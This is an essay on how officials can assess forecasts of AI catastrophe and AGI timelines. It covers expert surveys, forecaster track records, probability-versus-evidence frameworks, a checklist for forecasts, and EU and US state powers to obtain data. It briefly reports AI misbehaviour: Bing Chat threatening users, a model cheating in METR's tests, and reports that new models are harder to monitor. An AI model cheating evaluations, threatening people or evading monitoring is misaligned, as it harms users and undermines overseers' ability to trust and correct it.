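A newspaper could use the same survey to report accurately either that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not or that they put the chance of catastrophe at 2%.

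Another study shows how easily readers can confuse such definitions. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see their colleagues' reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* added that many risk frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". But the study's summary, a forum post titled *New paper*, explains that a catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the study and the panel may not disagree.

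Careful organisers can also misreport their own questions. In one of the panel's first surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict what other panellists would conclude about AI progress, then reported the answers as probabilities of the progress itself. According to comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the report after objections from readers, including titotal, the blogger who found the flaws in *AI 2027*. A reader without expertise in AI could find this error by comparing the question with the headline.

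The panel's conditional forecasts may be the most useful to officials. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median is 10%. Officials who disagree with the experts about the speed of progress can therefore assign their own probabilities to the scenarios. An official who gave these two equal chances, and ignored everything in between, would arrive at roughly 6%.

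The Institute has also begun asking AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median probability of 6% for such a catastrophe by 2050, three times the human experts' figure. Their individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's general forecasting test. That result is a good reason to consult such models about ordinary events, but a much weaker reason to trust them about catastrophe, where nobody has a record of success. The models have also presumably learned from much of the same writing as the human experts, so their forecasts should not count as four independent estimates.

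### How the forecasters have done so far

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that projected the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so an official should generally prefer a group median to one famous person's estimate.

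On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probability each had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

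Each of the four results favours the specialists by a factor of between 2 and 4. The results are not independent, because rapid improvement in language models was behind all of them. Their combined weight is therefore much closer to that of a single result than to the odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour that an official would get by multiplying the factors together. The groups' overall scores were also nearly equal.

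Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI researchers did so by less. Most forecasters expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one during the year at only 5%, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

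The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. That is a respectable record for people with an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, and a reason not to dismiss their capability forecasts out of hand. Todd also credits the forecasters who expected slower progress, most of whom correctly predicted no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

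### Whether a good record carries over to catastrophe

Superforecasters expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did, but the tournament's data do not support the conclusion that they therefore underestimate AI's dangers. The Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no meaningful relationship between accuracy and how likely they thought any long-run catastrophe was.

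AI capability and harm are only loosely connected. The panel estimated that the risk by the year 2100 would be about five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. The sceptics and the worried group agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century, but their risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. Someone who could forecast benchmark scores perfectly would still have no special knowledge of whether AI systems will acquire dangerous goals or how well governments will respond.

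A good short-run forecasting record still has some value. A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated how fast AI improves should explain why their low estimate of the probability of catastrophe does not rest on the same mistake. Recent progress in AI is evidence against an estimate that depends on powerful AI being 50 years away, but it has little bearing on one that depends on the difficulty of killing everyone.

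### The case for leaving the probabilities out of policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that officials should ignore all these estimates of extinction risk. They describe only three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate.

A forecaster might first count similar cases, as an insurer does when pricing a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. Statisticians call the group of similar cases a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

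A trusted theory can sometimes substitute for past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by estimating how much computation a human brain performs, but the essay calls their assumptions far more tenuous than those used for asteroids, and their predictions do not address loss of control.

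The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons the tournament's participants gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. In their view, expressing a hunch as "3%" only makes it look like the product of a method. Readers also cannot interpret the numbers consistently. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% chance of doom and called herself an optimist.

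They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring rule encourages higher estimates too, because it penalises a forecaster without limit for giving 0% to something that happens, but only slightly for giving 1% to something that almost never does.

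Their political argument is perhaps the strongest. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% is not such a reason. This matters most when a restriction burdens some people more than others, as it would if a government banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify.

### The replies

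Forecasters answer that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but they also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader's comment on the essay reasonably asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. An official who sets aside the 3% and 0.38% estimates still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is tiny or prevention is useless. If the official gave a probability, others could at least see what they were disagreeing with.

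Numerical estimates also make it possible to see how forecasters change their minds. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Over the same period, some newspaper commentators confidently predicted an invasion and others confidently predicted that there wouldn't be one. But the Metaculus forecasters could watch troop movements, and the question would soon be settled. An estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would be informative in the same way only if forecasters said in advance which events would change it, as the two groups did in 2023.

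Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk. That is a defensible principle of government, but it is not evidence of the size of the risk. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They advised anyone who insisted on using the estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters usually beat specialists. But in the tournament's results so far, the two groups have tied overall, and the specialists did better on AI.

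The critics are still right that no evidence supports 3% over 0.3%. The replies show why an official might want to know what experts think, but they give no reason to treat the median as a measurement. For example, it would be a mistake to multiply 3% by eight billion lives and put the result in a cost-benefit table beside the measured cost of a regulation.

Forecasts of what would happen under a particular policy can also mislead. Suppose forecasters think catastrophe is more likely if a country passes a strict AI law. They may expect countries to pass such laws when AI already looks dangerous, in which case the law is a sign of the risk and not its cause. Alexander reports that the Institute is studying how well AI forecasters distinguish a policy's effects from the conditions that prompt it. It has them predict a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay from the same point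 with one decision changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can inform policy, provided the outcome is clear enough to check, and Narayanan co-authored the paper by Murphy and colleagues on the expert panel. Clear outcomes are hard to define for the biggest milestones. The panel's question counts artificial general intelligence as having arrived when more than half the panellists agree that it exists. A vote makes the forecast possible to score, but it measures the panellists' opinions rather than what the AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for this question.

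In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which accepts that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast. They now see it as a serious possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow. They expect how quickly people and organisations adapt to matter more than AI's capability, and they mainly recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Their view is also a forecast, and it will be difficult to score because it has no numbers or dates.

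### Separating evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the problem is asking for a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that officials also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is, with whatever remains counted as ignorance.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what he calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might go by the sides you have seen and say 1/3. The three figures differ because you haven't seen half of the sides.

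Lohn represents an expert's view on AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, or everything the evidence does not rule out. He leaves out ignorance when he calculates the probability, which is C/(C + N).

Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the worried group, using their starting medians of 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics' view might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.0005/0.5, or 0.1%. The worried group's might be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.0005/0.002, or 25%. Both groups would then see the same evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptics would think they had much more evidence against it, while the worried group would think almost everything was unknown.

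Lohn acknowledges that these triplets are invented. Nobody asked the participants for them, and he thinks the two groups probably did differ about the evidence for catastrophe, based on the reasons they gave. The example shows only that two probabilities are not enough to identify where a disagreement lies.

It also exposes a weakness in the formula. The worried group's 25% comes entirely from the 0.2% of the question they claim to know about. If their evidence against catastrophe fell by just a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.0015 to 0.0005, the probability would rise to 50%. Another reasonable rule would split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. This would put the sceptics' probability at about 25% and the worried group's at about 50%, reducing a 250-fold disagreement to a twofold one with no change in either group's views.

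### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% and another puts it at 20%. Before combining these estimates, an official has to know what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent evidence that there will be no catastrophe, the experts' triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

The experts' combined weight is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's supports no catastrophe. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Belief in catastrophe is similar under the two rules, at 3% and 4.2%, but its Plausibility is 32%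 under Yager's rule and 4.2% under Dempster's.

If the other 85% and 80% are ignorance instead, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. Both rules then give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn also works through a case in which an official considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves the rest of their weight to ignorance:

| Treatment of the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
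|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either, because it treats the experts as independent sources of evidence. In this case, it gives the same answer as ordinary probability theory would if both experts had started from even odds and each had then found separate evidence that made catastrophe less likely. Together, the two sets of evidence make it less likely still. In odds, the calculation is 15/85 × 20/80, or about 0.044 to 1.

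But few people start from even odds of catastrophe. If both experts had started from 1%, each would have found evidence that made catastrophe more likely. The combined odds would then be 99 times higher, about 4.4 to 1, or a probability of 81%. An official who combines independent estimates without asking what probability each expert started from could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly 20.

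Most AI experts are not independent because they have read the same papers and arguments, so none of these calculations suits them well. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. If the experts are treated as 30% reliable, it gives a Belief of 5.2%, between their individual figures of 4.5% and 6%.

Lohn concedes that no rule is always right and that some produce paradoxes. Suppose two investigators disagree about why an AI system failed. One is 99% sure it was a coding error and the other is 99% sure it was a hardware fault, but each allows a 1% chance of sabotage. Combining their estimates with Dempster's rule gives a 100% probability of sabotage, because that is the only explanation both consider possible.

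Lohn also accepts that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, and could be worse, since they have had less practice. Their answers would also be harder to check, because a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%, for example, are compatible with almost any outcome. High Plausibility may also frighten people for no good reason, since when nobody knows anything, it is 100% both for a catastrophe and for the claim that AI will prevent one.

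Officials can ask Lohn's two extra questions without doing this arithmetic. If an expert who gives 25% says there is little evidence either way, more research might change the estimate a lot. If the expert instead describes strong evidence on both sides, officials can ask to see it.

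## What to demand of an AI forecast, and what regulators can obtain

An official could make eleven demands before relying on an AI forecast, including Lohn's proposal to ask about the evidence on each side. The table lists them in the order an official would use them, since checking the model behind a forecast is pointless until the forecast has been defined.

| Demand | A good answer | An evasive answer | Can a lay official judge it alone? |
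|---|---|---|---|
| A defined event and date | "An AI will pass this published test by 31 December 2027" | "Transformative AI is just around the corner" | Yes |
| A named person who adopts the number | "My estimate is 20%, and I will take questions on it" | "Leading experts put it at 10 to 25%" | Yes |
| The derivation | Each step from the data to the number, with guesses labelled as guesses | "Our model predicts it" | Only whether the steps are there |
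| Sources for the key inputs | Where each number came from, and who has changed it since | "Industry estimates" | Mostly |
| Sensitivity tests | The result when each key input changes, and when several change together | "The result is robust" | Yes, once someone has run them |
| A backtest | Predictions from old data beside what happened | A curve drawn through the same data it claims to predict | Partly |
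| The forecaster's scored record | Every earlier forecast, including the misses and those too vague to score | A few famous successes | Yes |
| Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance | The best evidence on each side, and what nobody knows | The same percentage again | Partly |
| Interests and funding | Employer, shares, grants and public positions | "We are independent" | Yes, if the disclosure is complete |
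| The strongest outside critique, with a reply | The critic's own words, and the points the forecaster concedes | "Critics don't understand the technology" | Partly |
| What would change the forecast | A named result, and how far it would move the number | "We update continuously" | Yes |

### Using the list

Prominent forecasts can fail the first demand. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks how likely the company thinks this is. Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50%, but others read differently. The essay also points out that the public may learn late that AGI has arrived if companies keep their strongest AI in-house. A good definition should therefore say who will be able to tell whether the event has happened.

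Someone has to be able to answer questions about the number, which Stuart Russell could not do for the estimates he cited in *Musk v. Altman*. This person can be the agency's own analyst, as long as they are ready to defend the number.

Lay officials will struggle most with the derivation, because they can see when a step is missing but often can't tell when one is wrong. It helps to trace each of the two or three most important inputs back to a measurement or a named person's guess, as AT&T's lawyers did with the slide deck behind Carl Shapiro's merger model. A guess is acceptable if the forecaster admits to it.

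Someone other than the forecaster should choose the changes in a sensitivity test, because forecasters can pick changes that don't weaken the forecast. One of the changes should be absurd, like the 15-nanosecond starting horizon that a Reddit user tried on *AI 2027*.

Since a forecaster can adjust a method until it passes a backtest, the official should also ask for a prediction about something due in six months and check the result. The test has to resemble the real forecast, unlike the Reactor Safety Study's backtest on meters and switches.

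Todd gives a good example of a scored record. He reviewed his March 2025 article and reported that its main claim, that four sources of AI progress would keep working, had held up so far, but that his figures for the end of 2026 were too low. Courts let bite-mark examiners testify without any such record.

When officials ask about a forecaster's interests, they should ask about beliefs as well as money, as the dispute over the judges' climate chapter showed. They should ask critics the same question. The answers should affect how much checking officials do, but should not determine whether they accept a claim.

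When a critic and a forecaster disagree on a technical point, the official can at least check whether the reply addresses the criticism. In his reply on *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland conceded specific errors, which is a better sign than a general defence. If the decision depends on who is right, the agency may need a neutral panel of the kind Judge Pointer appointed.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues did well at showing what would change their forecast. They named the METR estimate that had changed their view, reported that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate of progress, and asked readers to correct their mistakes.

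### Checklists that governments already use

Officials have written rules for checking models before. In 2012 the British government cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after finding errors in the modelling behind it. The Treasury then produced the *Aqua Book* (2015), its guidance on analysis for government. It separates the roles of the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and the assurer who checks it, and it calls for more checking when more is at stake.

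In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models banks use, for instance to estimate loan losses. Banks were to check a model's reasoning, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. They were also to assign "effective challenge" to people with the competence to find faults, an incentive to look for them, and enough influence to get them fixed.

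Both documents assume that the institution controls the model and can order changes to it. An official reading someone else's AI forecast usually can't. Backtesting is also much easier for loan defaults, which banks see in large numbers every year, than for AI catastrophes. But an agency could copy the most useful idea in both documents by making one member of staff responsible for challenging each forecast before the minister sees it. Otherwise, everyone in the agency may assume that somebody else has checked it.

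### Shane Legg's 65%

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%. His provisional estimate was 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The forecast has a probability, a deadline 13 months away and a named forecaster.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, which covers an earlier interview, describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg uses "full AGI" for the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Officials should therefore read "65% for AGI" as a forecast of minimal AGI, not of a machine that outthinks Einstein.

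People could still disagree about what meets the definition. Most people can plan a holiday, follow a film and learn a new job over several weeks. It isn't obvious whether an AI that could do everything except learn the job would qualify. Legg has discussed how to measure progress, but an official should ask which test will determine whether this forecast came true and who will run it.

An official can't tell from the 65% alone how Legg arrived at it, but can compare it with his earlier estimate of 50%. Going from 50% to 65% moves the odds from 1:1 to 65:35, a factor of about 1.9. In effect, Legg has treated the evidence since the interview as almost twice as likely if minimal AGI is coming in time as if it isn't. An official can ask what that evidence was, and should also ask whether "by 2028" in the earlier estimate included the year 2028. If it did, Legg has changed his mind more than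 the factor suggests, because he now gives a higher probability to a shorter period.

If Legg's 65% comes from a model, the official should ask for the model's inputs, sensitivity tests and backtest. If the figure is a judgement, Legg can say so, and the official should then drop those demands and pay more attention to Legg's track record.

Part of that record is public. According to Aigazine, Legg published a probability curve in 2009 that put the most likely date for AGI in the mid-2020s and the average date near 2028. He clearly did not invent the forecast to influence a law in 2026, so it passes one of Judge Kozinski's tests for the Bendectin experts. But holding a view for 17 years does not make it accurate, and nobody can score this forecast yet. Any other forecasts by Legg that can be scored would be more informative.

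Even the result at the end of 2027 will be modest evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives minimal AGI a 20% chance of arriving by then, compared with Legg's 65%. Its arrival would favour Legg's forecast by 65 to 20, or about 3 to 1, while its failure to arrive would favour the sceptic's by 80 to 35, or about 2 to 1.

Legg has competing interests. A company that sells AI gains if customers and investors believe major advances are near, but the same belief may encourage governments to regulate the company. An official could reasonably ask whether Legg owns Google shares.

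The official should also ask Legg to reply to forecasters who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, though some of the difference from Legg's estimate may come from the panel's definition, which depends on a vote of the panellists. Since Legg calls his estimate provisional, the official could ask him to name a result that would bring it below 50% by the middle of 2027.

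### The decision threshold

How hard an official should press Legg depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose a precaution means a loss of 1, whether or not the harm would have occurred, and would prevent a harm of 20, in whatever units the official prefers. If the probability of harm is p, doing nothing means an average loss of 20p. The two losses are equal when p is 1/20, so the official should take the precaution if the probability of harm is above 5%.

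If one forecaster says 8% and another says 25%, their estimates differ by a factor of three, but the official should act in either case and need not pay anyone to settle the dispute. If the estimates are 1% and 10%, the decision depends on which is closer to the truth, and the whole list is worth going through.

This assumes that the precaution removes all the risk. If it removes only half, the official pays 1 to avert an expected loss of 10p, and the threshold rises to 10%. The dispute between 8% and 25% now matters, because the precaution is worth taking at 25% but not at 8%. In general, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the product of the harm and the share of the risk that the precaution removes. That share is also a forecast, and officials should examine it as closely as the forecast of harm.

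Legg's 65% is the probability that minimal AGI arrives, so an official can't compare it directly with the 5% threshold for harm. The official also needs the chance of harm if minimal AGI arrives. If that chance is 10%, and we ignore harm from weaker AI, Legg's estimate gives a 6.5% probability of harm, which is above the threshold. A sceptic who gives minimal AGI a 30% chance of arriving gets 3%, which is below it. But if the chance of harm after arrival is only 2%, the probability of harm is below the threshold even if arrival is certain, so the official doesn't need to settle the dispute about dates.

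The threshold for extinction is tiny. If the harm is a million times as costly as the precaution, the threshold is one in a million, and the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both thousands of times above it. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any precaution against any catastrophe someone can describe, so officials should concentrate on whether the measure would reduce the risk at all. People can disagree even about whether a measure makes extinction more or less likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of restrictions on AI development illustrates.

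### How much evidence to require

The threshold sets how likely a harm must be, but not how good the evidence for that probability must be. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They wanted a plan that matches possible policies to different conditions, and research on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do without it.

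The best argument for a high standard is that precautions can hurt people too, as the loss of Bendectin did. If a government bans something on a weak forecast and turns out to be wrong, it may also find it harder to persuade people the next time.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. An official who relies only on such evidence will tend to miss harms that are new, hard to measure or embarrassing to a developer.

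They also argue that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer, a sceptic of climate action, called the science too uncertain for drastic measures. These examples don't show that every such call is unfounded, since Bendectin's manufacturer also insisted on evidence and was right. Officials can't tell from a demand for more evidence whether the danger is real, so they have to look at what research exists and who could do more of it.

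Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have had that information from the start, but the undisclosed ties do not refute the argument about committal policies.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and a duty to keep records or report accidents is hardly a highly committal policy. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that they gave regulators no particular role in it. An agency could satisfy most of both arguments by asking for more evidence as a measure becomes more expensive and harder to undo:

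| Measure | Cost if the forecast is wrong | What to demand first |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping and incident reports | Some paperwork, easily repealed | A defined event, a named forecaster and the forecaster's interests |
| Tests before release | Delays and some lost sales | Those, plus the derivation, input sources, sensitivity tests and an outside critique |
| A long halt to training, or a ban on publishing models | Large losses, some of them permanent | The whole list, an independent rerun of any model, and a neutral panel |

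Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download while an official waits a year for better evidence, nobody can recall the copies. A short delay to one release, with a fixed end date, may therefore warrant a lower standard of evidence than a permanent rule.

### What the European Union can obtain

Outside forecasters may answer an official's questions because they want to be believed. AI developers hold much of the important data and may prefer not to share it, so regulators need legal powers to obtain it. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The European Commission describes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. Companies that don't sign it must comply with the Act by other means.

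The Code comes closer than the American state laws to requiring a proper forecast. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories divide each main risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with "justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

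That covers the defined event, the date and much of the derivation. But the Code lets companies take into account jointly produced estimates, so similar forecasts from five developers could all come from one survey. It also lets them describe the probability and severity of harm in words, such as "moderate", which an official cannot compare with a decision threshold.

The Code has no provision for companies to score their past timelines, though it requires them to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set safety margins. After a few years, the EU's AI Office could do the scoring itself by comparing each company's predicted dates with the dates on which its models reached the tiers. Signatories review their frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on sale, log what they change and why, and give the Office an unredacted copy of every version within five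 business days.

Signatories also send the Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report must state the conditions under which the company's case for the model's safety would no longer hold, which is close to stating what would change the forecast. It must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can ask for more samples. A lay official could read them and might notice a model cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

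Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

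The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. They also wanted a separate foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" at the Office to track frontier AI and work out what it meant for enforcement. An agency in that position can collect forecasts from every developer but have nobody to read them critically.

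### What California and New York can obtain

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York amended its law in March to bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, also requires them to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

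These duties produce evidence, but they don't require a dated forecast like the one in the European Code. New York's definition of catastrophic risk is at least specific, since it covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Some secrecy is sensible if a report describes a security hole, but it means independent forecasters can't use the reports to check their predictions. Other states might still see the reports, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial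 regulators.

At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not clearly state how great the risk of catastrophic harm from their systems was. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that they also would not promise to hold back models that had not passed independent safety tests. A company may honestly not know how great the risk of catastrophe is, but it should be able to say what it has tested and what result would make it stop a release.

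New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state plans to have a research centre at Binghamton University evaluate AI systems independently and help the office review the companies' frameworks. The office has broad power to make rules, so it may be able to ask for more than the law lists.

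### Why access matters: the training compute estimates

Many AI forecasts depend on how much computation developers use to train their models. Companies rarely publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. He added that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

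An error like this can distort a forecast even if everything else in it is right. Suppose a new model performs as well as an older design would have with 10 times the computation. If the developer used only twice as much computation but outsiders think it used 5 times as much, they will credit better methods with a factor of 2 instead of 5. Forecasters who made that mistake would expect progress to depend mainly on huge data centres, and might underestimate how soon smaller developers could catch up.

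It also affects the law, because the RAISE Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 may fall outside that definition. Anthropic probably remains covered because of its largest models. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) argues that Kaplan's statement is consistent with those models having used more. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, which covers many more models, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds might soon exceed that threshold. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he worried that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that worry now looks better founded.

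Kaplan's figures are Anthropic's own account, given voluntarily. In an open letter, several civil society groups and Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about computation and test results. Careful questioning of outside forecasters would not have been enough, because an official could have put all eleven demands to one of them in November and received honest, complete answers based on the wrong number.
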